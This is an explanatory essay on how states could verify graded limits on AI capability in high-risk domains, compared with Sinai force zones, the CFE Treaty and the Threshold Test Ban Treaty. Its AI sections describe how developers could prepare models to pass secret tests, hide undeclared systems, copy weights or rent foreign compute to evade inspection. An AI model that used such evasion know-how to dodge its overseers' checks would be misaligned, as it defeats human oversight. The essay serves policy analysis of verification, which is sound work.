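# Verifying graded capability limits on AI systems in high-risk domains under international agreement

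## What a graded limit is and why AI capability is hard to observe

A graded limit is a rule with several levels, such as free, monitored and banned, instead of a single ban. Arms-control agreements have set such limits on armies, nuclear explosions and uranium enrichment. Researchers and some governments have begun to discuss similar limits for artificial intelligence in fields where a capable system could help kill large numbers of people. States would then have to check each other's compliance. Inspectors can count chips, read training records and logs, and run tests, but they cannot directly observe what a system can do.

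An imagined treaty might let an AI model help with routine biology anywhere and with dangerous pathogens only at laboratories on an agreed list, and forbid it from helping with weapon design anywhere. The listed laboratories form a *zone*, a geographic area or a set of sites or countries with its own limit. Biology is a *domain*, a field of use with its own limit. The same treaty could set different limits for cyber attack or research on AI.

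The rule's phrase "may help" could refer to what people do with the model or to what the model is able to do. A *capability* is what a system can do when someone competent tries to get it done, whether or not the system has done it yet. Clean logs are good evidence of compliance with a limit on use but weak evidence of compliance with a limit on capability, because a model that nobody has ever asked about anthrax may still be able to give detailed information about it. Drafters would have to choose between the two, and a limit on capability is stricter and much harder to check.

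Nobody can observe a capability directly, so inspectors need a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for the property the treaty limits. The proxy could be a score on a test of laboratory skills, or the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Drafters can also turn a proxy into a *counting rule*, which treats any item with a certain visible sign as having the property, whether or not it does. Under the imagined treaty, any model trained with more than an agreed number of FLOP might count as able to help with dangerous pathogens and have to stay inside the listed laboratories, even if its developer had trained it only on weather records. This rule avoids arguments over whether a particular model is dangerous, but it restricts some harmless models and may miss a small, specialised, dangerous one.

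### Three questions about compliance

*Monitoring* means collecting evidence, and *verification* means judging from that evidence whether a party complies. A party can break the pathogen rule in three separate ways, and evidence about one is often useless for the others.

A *declared* system is one that its owner has reported to the other parties, so inspectors know where it is and can ask to test it. Testing whether it is within its limit requires *elicitation*, which means using tools, prompts or further training to get the model to show its full ability. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

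A developer that knows the test questions in advance can also spoil the test by preparing a system that passes it and defeats its purpose (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). Inspectors therefore have a reason to keep their questions secret. In biology they have another, since a good question about weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The developer, in turn, wants to keep the model secret. Arms controllers faced a version of this problem with nuclear warheads and designed the *information barrier*, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only whether it passes.

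Software can do something comparable for AI. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how organisations can inspect code together and then run it on data that each keeps private. He thinks the underlying technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

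**Do people use it only where the treaty allows?** A model can pass every test and still be used by someone the treaty excludes. Suppose a listed laboratory runs the model on its own chips inside the permitted zone, and a scientist on another continent, outside the zone, logs in to work on a pathogen there. A treaty would have to specify which location matters, and inspectors would need different evidence for each. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent UN policy, includes both the location of AI systems and their use in a given industry among the things states could verify. It also warns that developers can get around restrictions by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

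**Do undeclared systems exist?** An *undeclared* system is one that its owner has hidden or left out of the report. Tests on declared systems cannot find it, however good they are. To find one, a state relies on its *national technical means* (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) and on people inside the other country who are willing to talk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts legal protection for whistleblowers as one of four routes to verification, along with audits, software records and checks built into hardware.

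Experts disagree sharply about how soon any of this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, plus a jointly checked data centre that can run computations without exposing either side's secrets. The paper is much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware-based checks between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even the optimistic estimate applies mostly to declared systems, because someone has to let inspectors in to install the hardware.

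### Why a model is harder to inspect than a tank

An AI system is harder to inspect than a tank. It can be in many places at once, it can be copied without a factory, its capabilities are not visible from the outside, and new software can give it different kinds of capability.

A trained model consists of its *weights*, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Copying the weights is a file transfer that leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the declared copy at the listed laboratory learns almost nothing about whether another copy exists elsewhere.

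A second copy of a model still needs chips to run on, which is why so many proposals focus on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can detect and count, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The Board considers devices including tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, which could show how much energy the chips used and how they communicated over time. But chips are general-purpose, and these devices cannot show what a computation was about. Training a model on vaccine design and training it on weapon design could produce the same meter readings.

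Domain limits are also difficult because one model serves many domains. The same system may plan yeast experiments and write software, and much of its information about making a vaccine is also information about the virus. A treaty that bans one use and allows a closely related one must therefore separate capabilities within a single model.

A model's capability can also change over time. With a search engine, a program for designing DNA sequences or more time to work on a problem, a model may be able to do things it failed at before, even though its weights haven't changed. Further training does change the weights, but the new file can be exactly the same size as the old one, on the same chips in the same building. A developer could have a model tested in March and train it further in April, and the inspectors' certificate would then apply only to the earlier version. So the parties would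 have to agree on what counts as the "system" (the weights alone, or the weights together with their tools) and on which changes require a new test.

Better access to a model's internals would not currently be enough to verify its capabilities. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for the companies that built them. Techniques for interpreting a model's internals are also not yet reliable enough to convince another party.

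### How much an alarm proves

Inspectors will therefore work with imperfect tests, and even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the imagined treaty covers 100 declared systems, of which 5 break the limit, and a test flags 80% of the violators and 10% of the compliant systems. On average, it will flag 4 violators and 9.5 compliant systems, so only about 30% of its alarms will be real.

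This surprises people who hear "80%" and expect most alarms to be genuine. Compliant systems outnumber violators by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more alarms than a high success rate on the small one. In general, if $p$ is the share of systems that violate the limit, $d$ the share of violators that the check flags and $f$ the share of compliant systems that it wrongly flags, then

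$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on $p$, and when nearly everyone obeys the treaty, most alarms will be false. With 1 violator among the 100 systems instead of 5, the same check gives 0.8 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so only about 7% are real.

A check usually yields a score, such as the number of dangerous questions a model answers correctly. Inspectors can adjust the balance by changing how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The middle row below is the example above, and the error rates in the other two rows are invented to show the direction of the effect.

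| Cut-off | Violators flagged | Compliant systems flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 30% | 4.75 | 28.5 | 14% | 0.25 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 57% | 2.5 |

With the strict cut-off, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong, but half the violators go undetected. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a single missed model could help someone start an epidemic, about 28 false alarms may be acceptable. But if every false alarm is a public accusation against a rival nuclear power, the treaty might collapse within a year.

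One way to ease the tradeoff between missed violators and false alarms is to run a second check after any alarm. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms 3.2 of the 4 real alarms and only 0.95 of the 9.5 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms are real. However, 1.8 violators now go undetected instead of 1. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since an honest vaccine maker's model might raise a false alarm on any test of virology.

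The 80% figure is also too high if violators prepare for the check, as a state that has decided to cheat presumably would. The calculation covers only the 100 declared systems and leaves out any hidden ones.

### What states have agreed so far

No known binding agreement sets graded limits on AI capability. As of December 2026, the closest things to one are a few political declarations and a channel for talks between the two leading AI powers.

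Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Chinese President Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit with President Trump in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese side uses "AI".

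Neither side has publicly explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Sharing incident reports is a much smaller task than limiting capability, but even that requires a shared definition that the two sides do not seem to have.

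The talks have moved slowly since. China's commerce ministry said that a first session had taken place and that another would follow by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the channel was still being set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which is the part of the dialogue closest to verification. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, though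 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of this.

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration with 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. In the text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. An opinion article in The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, describes "enable verification" as a power to verify compliance. The original wording is vaguer, because an institution that enables verification might judge whether a state complies or might only gather evidence for governments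 to judge.

The declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Nine more countries soon joined, and when the leaders met online in October they discussed sharing incident reports, for which Singapore's prime minister suggested a pilot programme, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

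Two further appeals followed in November. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Both companies and governments signed the other appeal, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other firms that signed promised to allow some independent testing of their models. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

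## Forces limited by zone: the Sinai and the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

States have far more experience limiting armies than limiting AI, and some of those limits on armies vary by location. Under the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured in 1967, and Egypt agreed to keep most of its army out of the part nearest Israel. The treaty's military annex divides the peninsula into three zones and adds a fourth inside Israel.

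| Zone | Location | Troops | Heavy equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised division, up to 22,000 people | Up to 230 tanks, 480 armoured personnel vehicles and 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions, up to 4,000 people | None; light weapons and wheeled vehicles only |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border | Egyptian civil police and international observers | None |
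| D | A strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, up to 4,000 people | Up to 180 armoured personnel vehicles, no tanks or artillery |

An Egyptian armoured attack would first have to cross two zones where the treaty permits no tanks. According to *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, an analysis from the Israeli security institute INSS, this buffer was meant to give both sides early warning. The zero limits also make the observers' work easier, because a single tank in Zone C is a violation, while in Zone A they have to count carefully to tell 230 tanks from 260.

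The treaty called for a UN force to verify compliance, but the Security Council never approved one. In 1981 Egypt and Israel set up their own body, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). Egypt, Israel and the United States fund it in equal shares, with smaller contributions from other states, according to the MFO. Its soldiers watch Zone C from fixed posts, and a coastal unit patrols the Strait of Tiran at the peninsula's southern tip. A Civilian Observer Unit travels through all four zones with liaison officers from the host country, mostly by car and sometimes by helicopter.

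The annex requires a round of checks at least twice a month unless the parties agree otherwise, and an extra one within 48 hours if either side asks. The civilian observers completed their 1,000th mission in February 2024, according to the MFO's *News & Media* page, an average of almost exactly two a month since April 1982. They have to infer little, because they count what is there, compare it with the annex and report any excess to both governments.

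### Exceptions by consent

The annex no longer describes the forces actually in the Sinai. In 2005, as Israel was about to leave Gaza, the two governments agreed that Egypt could replace a police battalion at Rafah, in Zone C, with military border guards, which the annex did not allow there. Any later change needed both governments' consent, as the Washington Institute noted. The observers check that the guards comply with the new agreement, including its terms on their number, weapons, location and infrastructure, according to the MFO's *our mission* page. Egypt and Israel have amended the agreement three times. The latest amendment, in November 2021, allowed more guards, but neither army said how many, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt, Israel Agree on More Egypt Border Forces in Sinai*.

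Larger exceptions go through the Agreed Activities Mechanism. If both governments consent to a deployment that the annex prohibits, the MFO does not report it as a violation, and the annex itself is unchanged. Egypt relied heavily on this mechanism in its campaign against jihadist groups in the Sinai. Yaari (2014), in *The New Triangle of Egypt, Israel, and Hamas*, estimated that Egyptian forces in Zones B and C often approached the strength of a light mechanised division, roughly what the treaty allows in Zone A. They had attack helicopters and one or two companies of tanks. The two governments renewed the permission every month, and Yaari expected the arrangement to become an unannounced revision of the treaty.

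This flexibility probably helped to save the treaty. Egypt could fight an insurgency that also threatened Israel, and neither government had to renegotiate the text in front of a hostile public. But observers now check compliance against the annex plus a private list of exceptions that can change from month to month, so an outsider who sees an Egyptian tank in Zone C cannot tell whether it is a violation. The MFO's annual report might have helped, but according to INSS, the organisation stopped publishing it in 2015 because people had used it for political ends.

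### Tanks, runways and tunnels

The mechanism also depends on Egypt requesting approval before it moves forces in. In early 2025 Israeli officials protested that Egyptian forces in the Sinai exceeded the agreed exceptions. Unnamed sources cited in *Israel challenges Egypt on secret Sinai military buildup*, a report by the pro-Israel news agency JNS, said that Egypt had for years moved forces in first and requested approval afterwards, and that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had always granted it. If that account is right, the weak point was Israel's decision to accept troops it knew about, rather than the observers, and that decision made it harder for Israel to object later.

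By September 2025 the complaint had shifted from troops to construction. Netanyahu gave US Secretary of State Marco Rubio a list of alleged violations, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. to press Egypt on military build up in Sinai* (2025). Israeli officials said Egypt had lengthened runways for fighter jets and dug underground facilities that might hold missiles. They admitted they had no evidence of missiles there, but said Egypt had not given a reasonable explanation for the facilities. One official also complained that the MFO had cut its surveillance flights dramatically.

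An Egyptian official denied the claims. Egypt's State Information Service then said in a statement that only national security guided the country's deployments, but replaced it with a milder one that stressed coordination under the treaty, according to Al Manassa's *Cairo defends Sinai deployments, slams Netanyahu's pressure campaign* (2025).

Infrastructure is harder for inspectors to judge than tanks, because a long runway can serve fighter jets or civilian flights. The annex requires any new airfield in the zones to be civilian, but leaves room for argument about improvements to old ones. Such an argument arose in May 2026, when Israeli media reported upgrades to the airfield at el-Gorah, about 12 km from the border. Samir Farag, a retired Egyptian general, responded in Asharq Al-Awsat's *تحركات تنموية مصرية في سيناء تُقلق إسرائيل وتعيد جدل «اشتراطات السلام»* (2026) that the treaty regulates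 forces and does not stop Egypt from developing its airfields. Satellite images can establish the runway's length, but not whether Egypt intends to use it for military aircraft.

The two governments have kept the treaty going throughout. Egypt coordinated a large live-fire exercise near the border with Israel in spring 2026, according to Africanews' *Egypt conducts live-fire military exercise conducted near Israeli border* (2026), although some Israeli media presented it as a threat. In October, after an Israeli minister warned that Egypt would lose the Sinai if it attacked, President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi called the treaty "the framework governing relations between the two countries", as quoted in Ynet's *'If they attack, there will be no Sinai'* (2026). No public finding by the MFO has settled the dispute over the runways and tunnels, and observers may not be able to settle a dispute of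 this kind.

### Limits on a continent

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe applied the same idea to everything between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. They wanted to make a surprise attack across Europe impossible, but nobody can count the ability to launch a surprise attack. So the drafters chose a proxy, five classes of equipment that such an attack would need, and gave each alliance the same ceilings:

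- 20,000 battle tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

Physical definitions turned the proxy into a counting rule. A battle tank, for example, was a tracked or wheeled armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 mm that could rotate 360 degrees. The definition did not depend on the crew's ability to drive it or the army's plans to attack.

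An alliance could stay within these totals and still mass all its equipment on the German border, so the treaty used nested zones, with the tightest limits in the centre. The table shows what each alliance could keep in active units, and the last row adds the equipment it could hold in storage.

| Area | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre: Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
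| Centre plus Britain, France, Italy, Denmark and the western Soviet districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| All of these plus Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga–Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flanks: among others Norway, Turkey, Greece, Romania, Bulgaria and the Soviet north-west and south | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| Whole area, active units | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |
| Whole area, including storage | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

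Each zone contained the one before it, so an army could always pull back from the centre without breaking an inner limit, but it could move towards the centre only if the inner limits left room. The flanks had their own limit because Norway and Turkey feared that the Soviet Union would move tanks from Germany to areas near their borders.

Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits, only the totals. A squadron can fly across Europe in hours, so a rule about where it was on a given day would have done very little to constrain it.

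### How the inspections worked

Every December, each state gave the others a unit-by-unit list of its forces as they would stand on 1 January, with each unit's location and the number of items it held. States also had to give 42 days' notice before permanently reorganising a unit, and to report within five working days if a unit's holdings in any class changed by 10% or more. Other states could compare the list with satellite pictures, which the treaty explicitly allowed, and with what their inspectors found on the ground.

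After the initial reductions, a quota required each state to accept inspections each year at up to 15% of its *objects of verification*, meaning the units and storage sites on its list. Inspectors announced their arrival in the country 36 hours ahead but named the site only once they were there. The host could not refuse the inspection and had little time to empty a tank park. Inspectors could look into any building a tank might fit into, but they had no right to enter through doors less than two metres wide.

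A second quota covered *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors could ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The state with 200 objects would face about seven of these a year. The host could refuse, but it then had to offer reasonable assurance by other means that no limited equipment was there.

A 15% quota sounds low. Suppose that inspectors choose at random and that a state hides too many tanks in a single unit. The chance that they visit that unit within a year is only 15%, and even after five years it is about 56%. But one unit's worth of extra tanks would not have won a war in Europe. A militarily useful violation would have to involve many units, and if the extra tanks are spread over ten, the chance of at least one visit within the year is

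$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{10} \approx 0.80$$

In practice, inspectors would do better than if they chose at random, because they could use intelligence to decide where to look. The quota was therefore high enough for them to catch a significant violation, and everyone could tolerate missing a small one.

The treaty also had some success against attempts to get around its limits. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. Afterwards, it claimed that three army divisions were exempt because it had transferred them to coastal defence. Western governments noticed both and held up ratification. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the three divisions and promised to destroy 14,500 pieces of equipment beyond the Urals. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces within the treaty area.

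### The flank dispute

The flank limit aged worse than any other part of the treaty. The Soviet Union had accepted it when the North Caucasus was deep inside Soviet territory, but after the Soviet collapse the region became Russia's southern frontier, with wars on both sides of it. Russia's share of the limit allowed it 700 tanks and 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units across all of its north-western and southern districts combined. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin asked the other parties to lift the limit, complaining that it restricted how Russia could deploy its army in about half of its own European territory. Turkey and Norway had reason to object because the limit protected them.

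Russia then sent an army into Chechnya, inside the flank zone, in December 1994. At the November 1995 deadline for meeting the treaty's limits, Russia was far over its share and said so openly. The other parties had to choose between declaring a major violation and changing the rule.

The treaty's parties changed the rule in May 1996. The revision kept Russia's flank limits but removed Pskov, Volgograd, Astrakhan and parts of Rostov and Krasnodar from the flank zone. It also gave Russia until May 1999 to comply, and until then Russia could keep up to 4,397 armoured combat vehicles in the original zone, compared with an earlier share of 1,380 including storage. In exchange, Russia agreed to supply more data on the area and accept up to ten extra inspections a year. This seems to me a sensible trade in principle, since a looser limit does less harm when neighbours can better monitor the forces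 it covers, but it also showed that a large enough violation could lead to a new limit.

 A second war in Chechnya took Russia over the limits again in 1999, and again it told the other parties.

At a summit in Istanbul in November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance ceilings with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit. Russia regarded the two matters as separate and objected that NATO was expanding into countries that had belonged to the Warsaw Pact. It suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped supplying data and receiving inspectors. The United States and its allies stopped sharing their treaty data with Russia in 2011. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the treaty's NATO members announced the same day that they would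 suspend it for as long as necessary.

The treaty broke down because Russia no longer thought the limits served its interests, and the other parties would not offer terms it wanted. Inspectors did not fail. Everyone knew roughly how many vehicles Russia had in the North Caucasus, largely because Russia had told them. The dispute was over whether Russia had a right to keep them there.

The treaty also had smaller failures of detection. In 1997 Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of Russia's parliament, disclosed that Russia had secretly supplied Armenia with weapons, including 84 tanks. The yearly data exchange had not revealed this. Inspectors also had no reliable way to count the weapons in breakaway regions such as Nagorno-Karabakh and Transnistria, where the recognised governments could not let them in. These gaps mattered a great deal to Azerbaijan and Moldova, but they did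 not bring down the treaty.

### Data centres, chips and weights

Inspectors could verify zone limits in the Sinai and in Europe because tanks are easy to count, too large to hide in quantity and slow to move. A division needs trains, fuel and weeks of preparation, so an inspector who sees it in one place can be fairly sure that it won't be 1,000 km away the next day. Sampling worked because a violator would need many extra tanks to gain anything from cheating.

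Large data centres share most of these features. They are fixed buildings that take a long time to build and use a lot of power, and a state could list them with coordinates much as the Europeans listed their regiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to computing on this scale, defined as thousands of AI chips working for several months. It divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks much like those of the European inspectors: accounting for all use of known data centres, and making sure that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. It lists satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods such as monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes.

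The chips inside can be counted, but they are harder to monitor. A server fits through an ordinary door, so inspectors barred from entering through doors less than two metres wide could miss a whole room of them. A truck can also take the chips across a border overnight. Some proposals would therefore gather them at declared sites, and others would have each chip report its location. Even a complete count would not show how the chips are used, and like the runway at el-Gorah, they have both permitted and forbidden uses.

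Model weights lack the features that made the zones work, since anyone with a copy can send another across a zone boundary over a network. Inspection quotas would also be less effective. A state that hides tanks has to hide them in many places, so a 15% sample of sites has a good chance of finding some. A state that wants to keep a forbidden model needs only one copy. If it keeps that copy at a single site, random visits have a 15% chance each year of reaching it, assuming the site is on the list.

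## Explosions limited by size: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only at declared sites, and not to test any with a *yield* (the energy an explosion releases) above 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, more than eleven times the estimated yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors could count what the treaties for the Sinai and Europe limited, but both countries tested underground, so each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away.

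### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had first tried to ban all tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake by the waves it sent through the Earth. An explosion pushes on the rock in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slide past each other, which produces a different mixture of waves. When the signal is weak, this difference is easily lost and inspectors have to visit the site, which also gives them an opportunity to spy.

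The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. That August they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

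A limit as high as 150 kilotons avoids most of the problem of telling explosions from earthquakes. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the United States could identify Soviet explosions above 10 kilotons with high confidence, even if the Soviet Union tried to hide them. Instruments in Norway had picked up a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away. The dispute over the 1974 treaty was therefore about how large the explosions were.

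### From a tremor to a number of kilotons

Seismologists describe an explosion by its *magnitude*, which is the logarithm of the height of its waves, corrected for distance. Each extra unit means waves ten times as high. The most common measure, written $m_b$, uses waves that pass through the body of the Earth, and it rises with the yield $Y$ in kilotons:

$$m_b = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

The constant $b$ determines how quickly magnitude grows with yield. The constant $a$ sets the overall level and depends heavily on the rock around and beneath the test site. Researchers find both by plotting magnitude against yield for explosions whose yields they already know. For American researchers, these were mostly explosions in Nevada.

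The US government classified the constants it used, but scientists published their own. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gave a formula for large explosions in Nevada that is equivalent to the first row below. The second row is a later formula for part of the Shagan River area at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan.

| Site | $a$ | $b$ | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
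|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.96 | 0.80 | 5.70 |
| Semipalatinsk (Shagan River) | 4.48 | 0.79 | 6.20 |

The values of $b$ are almost equal, but the same bomb registers about half a magnitude unit higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The formulas use different sets of magnitude readings, so this gap is only a rough measure of the rock's effect. The crust under Nevada is geologically young and active, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep below it absorbs much of the waves' energy. Semipalatinsk sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude the *bias* between the sites.

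A small error in $a$ produces a large error in yield. Suppose $b$ is 0.75 and American analysts use a value of $a$ that is 0.35 too low for the Soviet site. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons then gives a magnitude 0.35 higher than they expect, and they attribute the whole excess to a bigger bomb:

$$Y_{\text{estimated}} = 150 \times 10^{0.35/0.75} \approx 440 \text{ kilotons}$$

With the wrong value of $a$, a lawful test looks like one at almost three times the limit. Adding seismic stations doesn't help, because the yield estimates from all of them use that same value.

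Analysts can subtract a correction from the magnitude, but they have to know how big the bias is. The table shows the yield they would estimate for a 150-kiloton test under different corrections, again with $b$ at 0.75.

| Correction subtracted | Reading if the true bias is 0.35 | Reading if the true bias is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 kt | 600 kt |
| 0.20 | 240 kt | 320 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt | 205 kt |
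| 0.45 | 110 kt | 150 kt |

Too small a correction leads to false accusations. If analysts instead subtract too much, say 0.45 when the true bias is 0.35, the other country can test at about 200 kilotons and appear to be at the limit. It would have to know about the mistake to exploit it.

### The charge of cheating

The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after March 1976, when both countries began to observe the limit, and reached 6.2 in the following years. A magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to roughly 630 kilotons under the published Nevada formula. In 1977 the US government accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting and began subtracting 0.2, which still gives about 355 kilotons. It later raised the correction more than once, but in March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

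Many seismologists thought the administration had misjudged how the rock affected its yield estimates. Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields. Evernden and Marsh went further and accused the government of ignoring studies from the early 1970s, some from inside the Defense Department, that had already shown a larger bias. Evernden was a co-author of that early work, so he was partly defending himself, but the evidence did not depend on him alone.

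Some of the evidence came from surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada, so seismologists can use one formula for hard rock anywhere. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both surface waves and waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.35 made the two agree for the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 did so for Semipalatinsk. The travel times of waves through the rock under Semipalatinsk also supported a correction of 0.45. An explosion can distort surface waves by releasing stress already stored in the rock, but Evernden and Marsh reported that seismologists saw no sign of this in the large Semipalatinsk tests.

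Estimates of Soviet warhead yields provided a rougher check. The CIA had estimated, without seismology, that the warheads on several new missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction of 0.2, five big tests on Novaya Zemlya before 1976 came out at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With a correction of 0.35, they came out at 400 to 500 kilotons. The comparison assumes that the Soviet Union tested these warheads at full yield.

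Even with the larger correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests at Semipalatinsk, above the limit of 150. They suspected slight errors in the formula or unusual rock, and added that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have brought no technical advantage. That may be so, but a test over the limit would violate the treaty even if it brought no advantage. Sykes and his colleagues, using their own averages of the magnitudes and a correction of only 0.35, got about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests there between 1976 and 1986. Both teams rejected the charge of cheating, but their estimates differed by about 25 kilotons, so the answer still depended a good deal on the analysts' choices.

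The Office of Technology Assessment examined the tests as a group and found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error should produce such results, because even if a country always tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be above the limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had little reason to excuse the Soviet Union, studied the whole distribution and found it consistent with compliance.

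Some still found the rise in magnitudes after 1976 suspicious. One speculative explanation was that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

### Why calibration matters more than precision

The US Senate had still not ratified the treaty, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. In early 1987 the Defense Department told them that seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. With that uncertainty, the chance that a 300-kiloton test would read as 150 or less is below 1 in 40. For three such tests in a row, it is

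$$\left(\tfrac{1}{40}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64{,}000}$$

A cheat would also have to worry about an error in the other direction, which could make 300 kilotons read as 450.

This calculation works only if the errors are random and independent. An error in $a$ is the same for every test at a site, so if it hides one 300-kiloton explosion, it will probably hide the next two. For a treaty, a modest bias can therefore matter more than a wide random scatter. The bias can be removed by *calibrating* the site, which means setting off an explosion of known yield and recording its magnitude.

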